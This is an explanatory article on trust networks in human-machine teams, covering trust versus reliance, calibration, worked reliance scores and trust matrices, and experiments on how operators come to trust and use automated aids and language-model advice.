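# Trust networks in human-machine teams and reliance on automated decision aids

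## Trust, reliance and the network of ties between people and machines

A trust network describes who trusts whom, and how much, in a team of people and machines. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, use the idea to explain when people accept advice from automated decision aids. A decision aid is a machine that recommends, warns or classifies but leaves the decision to a person. Examples include a collision warning in a cockpit and a program that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray. The operator is the person who does the task and decides whether to use the advice.

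Operators sometimes rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See (2004) give examples of both in *Trust in automation*, a review from which much later work takes its definitions. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. At paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

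### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation "characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions matter, because an operator does not need trust if they can check every answer effortlessly or if they lose nothing when an answer is wrong.

Some writers have used "trust" to mean a willingness to take a risk on someone, or the risky act itself. To separate these uses, Lee and See borrow a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of accepting the aid's recommendation or leaving the task to it. A researcher who defines trust as reliance cannot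 use trust to explain reliance, and will also count any other cause of reliance as trust.

Many factors besides trust can affect whether an operator relies on an automated aid. An operator may trust an aid and intend to use it, but run out of time to switch it on. The effort of engaging it may outweigh the benefit. Workload also affects reliance, as does self-confidence, the operator's trust in their own ability to do the task unaided, which competes with trust in the aid. A high rating on a trust questionnaire is therefore only partial evidence of what an operator will do.

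Ratings of people's general tendency to trust automation should be interpreted with care. Lee and See describe a study in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman measured this tendency with a complacency scale, then had people monitor an automated system that sometimes failed. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the more complacent people detected 53.4% of failures, against 18.7% for the others, although one would expect them to miss more. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, but this needs more research.

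Many trust scores come from people who have never used the system. For *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) surveyed 711 people about facial recognition for the police and 227 about biometric payment. Respondents watched a short video, filled in a nine-item questionnaire and picked a phrase that described their trust, from "I trust it completely" to a complete lack of trust. The study aimed to help researchers interpret the questionnaire's scores. Beltrão and colleagues treat the top phrase as a possible warning of too much trust, and they accept that it is uncertain how far such a disposition carries over into behaviour.

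Trust also cannot always be estimated from reliance. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a summary of three research workshops, reports that experiments measuring both have found them to diverge. Operators cannot stop every minute to fill in a questionnaire, and the workshops left open how to track trust while people work.

### Misuse, disuse and the vocabulary of alarms

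The usual names for the two errors of reliance, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. They also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who do the rest of the job. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, treated it as established that operators often commit both misuse and disuse. For a single decision, the corresponding terms are over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice.

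False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and designers often create them by ignoring how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose that 10 flights in 10,000 have a real engine fault, and that a warning light catches all 10 but also comes on in 1% of the healthy flights. The light then gives about 100 false warnings, so only about one warning in eleven signals a real fault, even though the device classifies 99% of flights correctly. Pilots who ignore the light are making an understandable mistake.

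Studies of alarms distinguish compliance, which means acting when the aid signals, from reliance, which means not acting while the aid is silent. An operator can do one without the other. For example, a pilot who no longer believes a warning light when it comes on may still take an unlit light as proof that the engine is fine. Outside alarm studies, "reliance" covers both behaviors.

### Calibrated trust, and how to score reliance

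Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust, though later authors use "distrust" for something else. They also define resolution, which is how precisely trust separates good machines from bad ones. If one aid is right in 60% of cases and another in 95%, but an operator rates them 5 and 5.5 out of 7, resolution is poor. Their third property, specificity, is how far trust is tied to a particular function of the machine or a particular moment. If a camera system recognises vehicles well in daylight and badly in fog, an operator whose trust follows only the long-run average will trust it too much in fog and too little in daylight.

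Reliance needs its own score. For example, suppose an operator and an aid each answer a series of yes-or-no questions and disagree on 40 of them. Only these 40 cases are scored, because when the two agree, nobody can tell whether the operator followed the advice. The aid is right in 28 of the cases and the operator in the other 12. After seeing the advice, the operator follows it in 20 of the 28 cases where the aid is right and in 6 of the 12 where it is wrong.

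| | Aid was right (28 cases) | Operator was right (12 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator follows the aid | 20 correct | 6 wrong: over-reliance |
| Operator keeps own answer | 8 wrong: under-reliance | 6 correct |

The operator gets 20 + 6 = 26 answers right, compared with 28 for always following the aid and 12 for never following it. The advice therefore helped a great deal, but accepting all of it would have been slightly better. The operator overruled the aid 14 times, correcting 6 wrong answers and replacing 8 right answers with wrong ones. In a task like this, overruling the aid improves the score only if the operator is right more than half the time they do so.

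This operator had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but too little to beat a simple rule. They followed good advice 71% of the time and bad advice 50% of the time. Someone who accepted the same number of recommendations at random would have got about 22 right.

The score gives every error the same weight and ignores the operator's time, but some errors may matter more than others, and the operator may have other work to do. *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022), the chapter on trust in a US National Academies report on human-AI teams, cites Chiou and Lee's argument that relying on a machine can be sensible even when it does the task worse than the person would, if this frees the person for something more important. The chapter also notes that well-calibrated trust does not guarantee good joint performance. If the person and the machine tend to fail on the same cases, they have few useful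 disagreements to resolve, so knowing exactly how far to trust the machine helps very little.

Studies often use a cruder score, the number of times users follow the aid. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the concepts are distinct. The typical experiment varies how trustworthy the aid is and observes how much users rely on it. Researchers have linked the resulting count to both concepts.

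In the 40 cases, the operator followed the aid 26 times, or 65% of the time, and the aid was right 70% of the time. Rates this close can occur whether the operator's reliance was well or poorly calibrated. An operator who followed the aid 26 times, and only when it was right, would have scored 38 out of 40. One who followed it on all 12 wrong recommendations and 14 right ones would have scored 14. Finding out what an operator thought of the aid requires a separate measure of attitude.

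Benk and Sokol also object more broadly that trust can be called calibrated only if someone knows which recommendations were correct. That is possible in what decision theorists call small-world problems, where the options and their consequences can be listed. It may be impossible in large-world problems, where the goal itself is unsettled. Their example is a hiker who follows a tool's correct advice about the shorter path, finds no shelter there when a storm breaks, slips and is hurt, because the advice addressed the wrong question. They consider the reply that calibration merely needs better mathematics, and mention a framework by Guo and colleagues that compares users with an ideal decision-maker, but argue that such a benchmark works only once the decision problem is settled.

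That is a valid limitation of scores like the one above, but it matters less for laboratory tasks where the experimenter has set the right answers in advance. The complaint about measurement applies fully to those tasks.

### The network as a graph and as a matrix

A team with more than two members needs more than one trust score. A directed, weighted graph is the natural way to record these scores, with people and machines as its points. Each tie is an arrow from the member who trusts to the member who is trusted, and its weight is the level of trust. The same information fits in a matrix, with a row for each member who trusts and a column for each member who is trusted.

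Here is a matrix for two operators, A and B, and two aids, X and Y. The values are invented and use a scale from 0 (expects no help) to 1 (expects help without reservation).

| Who trusts | Operator A | Operator B | Aid X | Aid Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | – | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Operator B | 0.5 | – | 0.6 | |
| Aid X | | | – | |
| Aid Y | | | | – |

Each row shows how much one member trusts the others, and each column shows how much the others trust one member. Operator A trusts aid X far more than aid Y, so A's trust is specific to the component. An operator with a single system-wide level of trust would have the same number in both cells. The two operators' trust in aid X is 0.9 and 0.6, and an average of 0.75 would describe neither of them. The dashes mark the cells that pair a member with itself, where a researcher could enter the operators' self-confidence.

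Operator B's cell for aid Y is empty because no tie is on record. B may never have worked with Y or heard about it, or nobody may have asked. A zero would mean that B has formed a view of Y and expects nothing from it. Tielman and colleagues make the same distinction between the absence of trust and distrust, which they define as the belief that someone may not act in one's interest. The National Academies committee also cites evidence that distrust is related to trust but is a separate construct, so a person can hold some of both. For example, an operator might think an aid is highly accurate but suspect that an intruder has tampered with it. If the committee is right, a careful study would record trust and distrust separately for each tie instead of using one number.

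The aids' rows are empty for a different reason: these two machines hold no estimate of anyone's trustworthiness. Some machines do hold such estimates. For example, a robot might track how reliably each human teammate finishes a job and use that to decide whom to ask for help. Tielman and colleagues call this artificial trust and report that the term is controversial, partly because some researchers hold that only humans can trust and partly because people dislike the idea of a machine classing them as untrustworthy. The robot's estimates can go in its row whether or not they are called trust.

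A trusts B at 0.8 and B trusts A at 0.5. Both values can be correct because each cell records a different person's attitude, so the ties need arrows to show who trusts whom.

The ties between the two people matter to a study of decision aids because trust in an aid can pass from one person to the other. Lee and See distinguish what a person learns about an agent directly from what they learn through reputation and gossip, and they say that the effect of indirect information depends partly on the strength of the links in the social network. Suppose A tells B, who has no experience of aid Y, that Y is poor. B's first opinion of Y will depend partly on how much B trusts A.

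If B's trust in A is 0.5 and A's trust in Y is 0.4, multiplying along the path gives B a trust of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 in Y. B would then trust Y less than A does, simply because B has doubts about A. That cannot be right, because those doubts should leave B closer to whatever B would have assumed without A's opinion. If B would have given an unknown aid 0.7, and gives equal weight to this assumption and A's opinion, the result is 0.55. Any model in which trust spreads has to choose a rule for combining opinions. The share that A's opinion receives is an influence weight, which is a separate quantity from trust, even where a modeller sets the two equal.

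The matrix also has no place for trust in the team as a whole. Organisational psychologists, whose work Tielman and colleagues summarise, define team trust as members' shared belief that they can rely on one another, and treat it as emerging at the level of the group. Studies of teams with AI members have more often collected individual beliefs. *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human AI teams*, a theoretical framework accepted for publication in 2023, argues for considering both levels. A researcher can add a fifth column headed "team" and ask each person to fill it in, but there is no reason to assume that each answer will equal the average of the other cells in its row.

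### Why research moved beyond the single pair

A team of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1) possible ties, which is 2 for a pair, 12 for the team above and 56 for a team of eight. This growth partly explains the appeal of studying one operator and one aid. Pairs are also well suited to studying how trust responds to a machine's successes and failures, and the National Academies committee calls studies of them critical for this. But the committee objects that such studies cannot show how trust spreads or how it affects an organisation. It asks for research on teams of three to eight, teams of teams and networks.

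The committee criticised the research it reviewed because too few studies looked at the organisation and people around an AI system, and too many treated trust as just one cause of reliance or compliance in a risky moment. It recommends Chiou and Lee's relational account instead, in which trust grows out of repeated decisions where a person and a machine each affect the outcome for the other. Researchers describe each decision with a two-by-two table of the choices open to each side and the outcome of each combination. The table shows whether the two only have to time their actions well (coordination) or whether one has to give something up for the joint goal (cooperation).

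The committee therefore suggests measuring cooperation as well as reliance, for instance by observing whether a team member helps another when doing so takes time or resources. Goals also affect trust. An AI system that performs well may still lose people's trust because it acts on a wider range of information than they can see, so its choices look wrong to them. An accuracy score for the aid would not reveal this loss of trust.

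Even the relational model, as the committee presents it, includes only two agents. It leaves out groups of three or more and the way distrust might spread through reputation. Yet the committee considers it a consistent finding, from Lee and See onwards, that other potential users of a machine affect a person's trust in it. The committee also cites research in which trust in a technology affected passive users, who do not operate the machine themselves but deal with others through it.

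*Distributed dynamic team trust in human, artificial intelligence, and robot teaming* (Huang, Cooke and colleagues, 2020) sets out a framework for the larger group. Huang and colleagues start from the premise that every person with a stake in the team has some level of trust in its artificial agents. This level affects how well the person works with the agents and with other people, how far the person trusts those people, and how far those people trust the agents. A change in one cell of the matrix can therefore change another, in the same row or a different one. The framework calls trust "distributed" because it is spread over many ties and "dynamic" because it changes over time. Huang and colleagues argue that earlier measures mostly captured one user's trust in one machine at one moment.

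Questionnaires are a clumsy way of measuring these ties. Filling in all the human rows of the small matrix takes six ratings, and to follow a mission the researcher has to collect them repeatedly while the crew works. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed also using the traffic between team members to model the ties, though this proposal still needed experimental data. A later paper, *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (2023), likewise argues that the framework requires metrics of members' activity and interactions. It uses only metrics for which every team member, robot or human, can acquire information, and it describes trust as a ladder that teammates move up and down during a mission. It also left the experiment for future work.

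Interaction data accumulate without interrupting anyone, but like reliance, they are behaviour, so trust still has to be inferred from them. If operator B sends aid Y a stream of queries, B may value its answers or may be checking up on it. If the queries stop, B may have come to trust Y completely or may have given up on it. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from a message log unless it also records what the messages were about and what B did next. Even then, they would want a few direct ratings to check the inference.

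## One operator and one aid: how experience changes trust and use

The smallest trust network has one operator, one aid and a single tie, the operator's trust in the aid, along with the operator's self-confidence. Researchers need this case as a baseline for studying every larger network. If a colleague criticises an aid and the operator's trust in it then drops by five points, a researcher can attribute the drop to the criticism only after estimating how much the aid's own recent errors would have lowered trust anyway.

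### How trust moves after each answer

Most studies measure trust once, at the end, but in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) asked 75 people to rate their trust in an automated aid after each of 40 decisions. Participants first viewed 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing about famous people so that the pictures would be harder to remember. In each trial they saw two pictures and had to choose the one they recognised. The aid recommended one of them, the participant made a final choice, and the screen showed whether it was correct. Participants then marked their trust on a line, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100. The aid was right in 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the group. Participants knew that it made mistakes but not how many.

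The first answer, the advice and the final answer could each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Two almost never happened, because people hardly ever abandoned an answer that the aid agreed with. The other six changed trust as follows.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Mean change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
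| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Correct advice raised trust, and wrong advice lowered it about three times as much. Trust fell most after over-reliance, when a participant gave up a right answer for the aid's wrong one. When the participant kept the right answer despite the aid's error, trust fell by only 3.7 points. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because people judged the advice partly by how the trial ended. This worries them because the final result also depends on the operator.

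Trust also rose more when the aid corrected a participant than when it agreed with a correct answer (1.9 points against 1.2). Yang and colleagues treat this contrast effect as another bias, but that is debatable. If trust is the expectation that an aid will help, an aid that corrects an operator's mistake has given more help than one that repeats what the operator already knew. Trust may also have fallen more when the aid was wrong and the participant had been right, but this effect was too weak to be confident about.

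The middle rows also show why trust and reliance should be recorded separately. Of the 75 participants, 72 kept a wrong answer at least once despite correct advice from the aid. Their trust then rose by 1.6 points on average, so people can trust an aid more right after ignoring it.

Failures changed trust more than successes did, partly for arithmetical reasons. Suppose an operator's trust is steady and the aid is right eight times out of ten. If trust rises after each success and falls after each failure, it stays level only if each fall is four times as large as each rise. Steady trust in any mostly reliable aid therefore requires failures to count for more, so the asymmetry alone does not show that people judge machines unfairly.

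The three groups saw different numbers of failures, but the size of the changes in trust did not differ detectably between them. After the last trial, mean trust was 56.6 for the 70% aid, 73.8 for the 80% aid and 81.6 for the 90% aid. Yang and colleagues conclude that reliability affects final trust through the build-up of these small changes.

However, fixed steps cannot fully explain how trust changes. If trust rose by about 1.5 points after each success and fell by about 4.3 after each failure, the 90% group should have finished about 45 points above the 70% group, but the actual gap was 25. Trust must level off at some point, and the same research group has included this in a model that treats trust as a Beta distribution.

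The experiment measured trust with a single question and used a simple memory task, with a bonus of a few dollars at stake. Yang and colleagues suggest repeating it with harder tasks, such as medical decisions.

### From trust to use: a model with a threshold

Operators of industrial plants usually leave a controller running and take over if they come to doubt it, rather than deciding afresh every few seconds. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, modelled this choice using decision field theory, in which a person weighing two options builds up a preference for one until it passes a threshold. The original theory covers single decisions. Gao and Lee extended it to a series of decisions, in which each choice affects what the operator can see next.

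The model starts with the operator's estimates of the aid's capability and of their own. After each trial, the estimate of the aid moves part of the way towards the true value, and it moves further if the display shows clearly how well the aid is working. If the operator cannot see the aid's performance, the estimate drifts back towards its initial value.

Belief then feeds into trust:

new trust = (1 − *s*) × old trust + *s* × current belief + random noise

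The number *s* lies between 0 and 1. When it is small, trust changes slowly and old experience affects it for longer. The same rule updates self-confidence from the operator's belief about their own ability. Preference for the aid is trust minus self-confidence.

An operator using the aid switches to manual control only when preference for the aid falls below −*θ*, and an operator in manual control returns to the aid only when that preference rises above +*θ*. Between these values, the operator keeps the current mode.

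This example uses Gao and Lee's values of *s* = 0.5 and *θ* = 0.27. For simplicity, it leaves out the noise and assumes the operator sees the aid's capability perfectly after each trial. Self-confidence stays at 0.6. Trust starts at 0.9, the aid's normal capability, with the aid switched on. A fault then cuts its capability to 0.2 for four trials.

| After trial | Aid's capability | Trust | Preference | Next trial |
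|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | −0.05 | automatic |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.38 | −0.22 | automatic |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.29 | −0.31 | manual |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.24 | −0.36 | manual |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.57 | −0.03 | manual |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.14 | manual |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.22 | manual |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.26 | manual |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.28 | automatic |

The operator uses the faulty aid for three trials, then leaves the repaired aid off for five. After trial 6, they already trust the aid more than themselves, so a questionnaire given then would lead us to expect them to be using it.

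The operator takes longer to switch the aid back on than to switch it off because the working aid's capability exceeds the operator's by only 0.3, just above the threshold. If the repaired aid had a capability of 0.85, preference would level off at 0.25 and, without noise, the operator would never switch it back on.

This example assumes that the operator can watch the aid while it is off. Air traffic controllers can see how a radar is performing even when they do not accept its information, but nobody can see how well a photocopier's automatic sorter works without using it. If the aid in the example were like the sorter, the operator would take over after trial 3 with a belief of 0.2 and learn nothing about the repair. Gao and Lee tried a setting in which belief recovers one-fiftieth of the way to its starting value in each trial. At that rate, the operator would leave the repaired aid off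 for more than 150 trials. Gao and Lee suggest that whether operators can watch an aid while it is off may explain why trust and use recovered quickly after faults in some earlier experiments and slowly in others.

In the experiment used to test the model, 24 people ran a simulated plant that pasteurises orange juice. Faults of growing size affected either the automatic controls or the manual ones. The model accounted for between 74% and 79% of the variance in operators' use of the automation across four conditions. It also reproduced the finding that, within a trial, people used automatic control either all the time or not at all.

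The threshold is essential to that result. In the condition that Gao and Lee used for comparisons, the fit fell from 79% to 6% when they set the threshold to zero. The evidence for inertia in trust is weaker. When they set *s* to 1, so that trust followed current belief without delay, the model still accounted for 77%. With a perfectly clear display, which removes the delay in belief, it accounted for 80%. The data on use therefore do not show which delay matters, or whether both do. Gao and Lee also chose some values to fit the same data, and they acknowledge that a good fit does not by itself establish a model.

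In Gao and Lee's equations, the operator's own mistakes lower self-confidence but do not affect trust in the aid. But Yang and colleagues found that, in the picture task, the same correct advice raised trust more when the participant had been wrong. They infer that trust and self-confidence are probably not independent, in which case the model needs a link between them.

Operators also differ in how readily they switch. *The Impact of Automation Conditions on Reliance Dynamics and Decision-Making*, which reanalysed data from an earlier study, found that poor performers changed their decision less often than good performers, used the automation for longer periods, and tended to stay with it even when it was performing badly. In the model, either a high threshold or low self-confidence could produce this pattern. The two causes call for different remedies, since feedback on an operator's own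 skill might correct low self-confidence but would not necessarily make the operator quicker to act on a change of mind.

### Taking part of the advice

When the answer is a number, an operator can accept part of the advice. If they first estimate 48, the aid recommends 54, and they settle on 51, they have moved halfway, so the weight of advice is (51 − 48) / (54 − 48) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the aid, and 1 means they adopted its answer.

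Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, measured the weight of advice in 89 people, about half of them students and half recruited online. Participants estimated the proportions of blue and orange dots in a field, received a recommendation, gave a second estimate and then saw the true value. The recommendations were accurate at first, became much worse, and then recovered. The weight of advice records what people did, so it measures reliance, although Love and colleagues call it a measure of trust.

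| Advice | Own error | Advice error | Final error | Weight given | Ideal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.06 | 0.75 | 1.58 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Poor | 2.91 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Accurate again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.79 | 0.46 | 0.93 |

Errors are in percentage points. The last column applies the standard rule for combining two independent estimates and does not come from the study. The rule sets the weight on the advice to the square of one's own error divided by the sum of both squared errors. These weights are approximate because the rule uses standard deviations, while the study reports average errors.

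Participants adjusted their reliance on the aid in the right direction, but by much too little. At first they gave good advice about 60% of the weight it should have had, and this fell to about half after the period of poor advice. They gave poor advice slightly too much weight. Copying the aid in the first phase would have cut their error from 1.58 to 0.75.

Love and colleagues mainly wanted to know how people react when the advice is far from their own estimate. People might doubt themselves and move proportionally further toward the advice, or doubt the machine and move proportionally less. The researchers fitted a model of each reaction to every participant's answers, along with a simpler model in which people average the two numbers using weights that don't change with distance. The averaging model fit best for 63 people in the first phase and 50 in the last. The self-doubt model fit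 best for 16 and then 22 people, and the model of doubting the machine for 10 and then 17.

"Averaging" here means combining one's own estimate with the aid's current recommendation. The aid's past results affect the weight used in that average. Not everyone averaged consistently, and averaging was the best model in both phases for only 36 of the 89 participants. Love and colleagues point out that their task repeated the same kind of judgement many times, with feedback after each one. In earlier research with varied questions and no feedback, people often mixed averaging with choosing one answer outright. An operator who handles a different problem each time may behave more like those earlier participants.

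The weight participants gave the advice did not fully recover after the poor phase, although the advice was as accurate as before. Participants had become slightly better at the task, which could justify relying on the advice a little less, but their final answers were worse than in the first phase, so the lost reliance hurt their performance.

Love and colleagues offer an explanation that also bears on the asymmetry in the picture task. Someone who trusts an aid expects its answers to be close to the truth, so a single bad answer contradicts that expectation. Someone who distrusts it expects its answers to vary widely, so a single good answer gives them no reason to change their mind. One failure can therefore undermine trust that one success cannot restore. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

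Participants reacted strongly only after they saw the error. On the first trial of the poor phase, before feedback revealed the change, they still gave the recommendation a weight of about 0.50, down from 0.59 on the previous trial. The statistical evidence for that small drop was ambiguous. An aid with a good record can therefore mislead its operator at least once, and possibly for much longer if nobody reveals the correct answers.

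### Alarms that operators cannot check

In the studies above, operators could judge each case for themselves. With some alarms, they cannot see the underlying data and have to decide based only on whether the alarm goes off. It then matters how often there is a problem when the alarm goes off and how often there is none when it stays silent.

Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that indicate a real problem. Negative predictive value is the share of silences during which nothing is wrong. The warning light in the earlier engine-fault example has a positive predictive value of about 9% and a negative predictive value of 100%. If the manufacturer made the light less sensitive, so that it caught 8 of the 10 faults and gave 8 false alarms, its positive predictive value would rise to 50%. Its negative predictive value would drop only slightly, to 99.98%, even though the light would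 now miss two faults.

A meta-analysis of research from January 1996 to June 2021 examined whether operators without access to the raw data respond to these values. The US National Science Foundation's public repository lists it beside *The Impact of Automation Conditions on Reliance Dynamics and Decision-Making*. The analysis related positive predictive value to compliance (acting on an alarm), negative predictive value to reliance in the narrow sense (doing nothing while the aid is silent), and the aid's overall success rate to how often people followed it in general. In all three cases, people followed better aids more often. They seemed to adjust their reaction to silence more than their reaction to alarms.

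The search found only 8 records, with 68 data points between them. Data points from the same record are not independent, so the analysis used multi-level models. Whatever the exact results, researchers should report hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences separately. As the warning light example shows, an aid can have a high overall success rate and still give many false alarms.

### Language models and the cost of ignoring them

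Language models can answer questions on many subjects, often better than the person asking, so rejecting their advice can reduce accuracy. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, using data from ChatBench, an experiment on the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk. Workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, stated their confidence, read a reply from one of two models and then gave a final answer. The analysis covers 315 workers and 2,199 pairs of answers.

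Help from a model raised workers' accuracy from 61% to 82%, but they gave its evidence only 28.5% of the weight that an ideal statistical reasoner would have. When GPT-4o disagreed with them, they followed it about 70% of the time. Under a rule that Kong and colleagues fitted to the data, they would have followed it about 92% of the time, and accuracy would have risen from 85.1% to 87.7%. GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%, so the workers would have done slightly better by accepting all its answers.

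For Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller and weaker model, however, the rule fitted by the same method did 1.4 percentage points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues suggest that the workers could read the model's reasoning and reject bad answers, while the rule used only two numbers, the worker's confidence and the model's accuracy on the question.

The second number also makes 92% a demanding standard. The researchers calculated it by asking the model each question up to 50 times, but a worker who sees one reply cannot know how often the model gets that question right. Some of the gap between 70% and 92% therefore comes from missing information, which urging workers to trust the model would not provide.

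Kong and colleagues also show mathematically how a person can give an aid too much weight, even when its evidence is sound, by treating overlapping evidence as independent. This mistake is called correlation neglect. Suppose a worker has two clues about an answer. One favours it by 3 to 1 and the other counts against it by 4 to 1, so the combined odds are 3 to 4 and the worker rejects it. The aid has used only the first clue and recommends the answer at 3 to 1. If the worker treats the recommendation as new evidence, counting the first clue twice, the odds become 9 to 4 in favour and the worker accepts an answer that their full evidence counts against.

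For a worker who ignores overlap completely, a weak enough model does harm once the shared part of its evidence exceeds 1 − *w*/2, where *w* is the weight the worker gives the model as a fraction of the ideal weight. This limit is 50% at full weight and about 86% at the observed weight of 28.5%. Low trust can therefore protect people from a weak aid that mostly repeats what they know. But the workers had little need for this protection, because the estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and Kong and colleagues could rule out that workers ignored overlap completely. Their caution also led them to underuse good advice from the stronger model.

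### Experts with something at stake

Under-reliance was much rarer among the trivia players whom Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied in *AI, Take the Wheel*. The 23 players had years of competitive experience and formed nine teams. For some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer for points. The study therefore involved more than one operator and one aid, but like the experiments above, it compared answers before and after people saw the advice.

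When a team was wrong and at least one system offered the correct answer, the team kept its own answer in 3.9% of 998 opportunities. When a team was right and at least one system was wrong, it abandoned its answer in 1.7% of 666 opportunities. The first figure slightly understates how often teams failed to adopt an available correct answer, because it excludes teams that switched from one wrong answer to another. It is also not comparable to the 30% of disagreements in which crowd workers did not follow GPT-4o, because the model was wrong in some of those.

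Most of the missed advice came from confident teams. They kept a wrong answer in 16.9% of opportunities, compared with 1.1% for unsure teams. One would expect this from Gao and Lee's model, in which high self-confidence can outweigh trust in a good aid.

Teams did worse when a machine agreed with their wrong answer. When one system repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team kept the wrong answer 64.5% of the time, though there were only 31 such cases. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Another possibility is correlation neglect, in which the team treats the system's answer as independent support even though both made the same mistake for the same reason.

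The tournament also tested delegation, where people let a machine act before they know what it will answer. In a buzzer round, the AI teammates could answer for the team, and a wrong answer could lose points. Teams could mute a teammate for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and those eight achieved 79% of the gain available to someone who knew every answer in advance. Still, 73% of muting decisions came later than that ideal. Some delay was inevitable, because a team has to see a few mistakes before it can judge a teammate. Early decisions were less common but further from the ideal, coming nearly ten questions too soon on average in a round of twenty, and they deprived teams of a system that was still useful.

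The players also improved with practice. When the two systems disagreed, teams picked the correct one 27% of the time at first and 75% later. Repeated use with quick feedback may therefore reduce poor reliance without any change to the aid, though players in a competition have unusually strong reasons to pay attention.

Results from crowd workers are least likely to carry over to professionals who are already good at the task. The ChatBench workers were right 61% of the time alone, so a strong model had many errors to correct and relatively few right answers to overturn. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology professionals, wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, while correct advice fixed a wrong judgement in 29. The 38 are about 7% of all assessments, but the AI was right in some of those, so the rate when its advice was wrong must have been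 higher. Time pressure did not change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) examined clinicians' decisions when the AI was inaccurate. Their accuracy was 63% alone and 53% with the AI's prediction, and false positives rose from 28% to 44%. When the system withheld low-confidence predictions, accuracy rose to 62%, but clinicians missed more real cases.

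Kong and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to medicine or hiring. Encouraging people to follow an aid more often would have helped the crowd workers who had GPT-4o. The same encouragement would probably have led the pathologists to accept more wrong advice as well as more correct advice, so whether it would have helped them depends on how much correct advice they were ignoring.

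## One operator and several aids: whether one faulty aid lowers trust in the rest

Many operators work with several aids at once. A car may have adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, along with a collision warning and a lane-keeping system. In a trust network, the driver has a separate tie to each aid. If the cruise control brakes for no reason, the driver may also trust the collision warning less, even though the fault is usually evidence only about the cruise control. Researchers call it contagion when a change in one tie changes another without new evidence about the second machine.

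### Two hypotheses and their predictions

Under the component-specific hypothesis, an operator has a separate level of trust for each aid, so one aid's failures affect trust only in that aid. Under the system-wide hypothesis, the operator has a single level of trust for the whole set.

Suppose aid X is always right, aid Y is right 70% of the time, and each gives 100 recommendations. An operator who pools the two records sees 170 correct recommendations out of 200, so they treat both aids as 85% reliable. Suppose also that the operator checks a random share of each aid's recommendations, equal to their doubt about that aid, and finds every error among those they check.

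| How the operator sees the aids | Checks on X | Checks on Y | Y's errors caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately: X 100%, Y 70% | 0 | 30 | 9 |
| Pooled: both 85% | 15 | 15 | 4.5 |
| Doubt spreads to X only: X 85%, Y 70% | 15 | 30 | 9 |

An operator who pools the aids does as much checking as one who keeps them separate, but spends half of it on an aid that never errs and so catches half as many errors. In the last row, the operator trusts X less because of Y's failures, but doesn't trust Y more because of X's good record. This operator wastes 15 checks and still catches nine errors. Full pooling therefore lets more errors through, while trusting the good aid less only wastes time, as long as the operator checks its advice instead of rejecting it outright.

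As the number of perfect aids grows, each of them should lose less trust, and the operator should overtrust the faulty one by more. If one aid is 70% reliable and the rest are perfect, the pooled reliability is 92.5% for four aids and about 96% for eight. With eight aids, the operator in this example would still make 30 checks, but only about four would fall on the faulty aid, and they would catch about one of its 30 errors.

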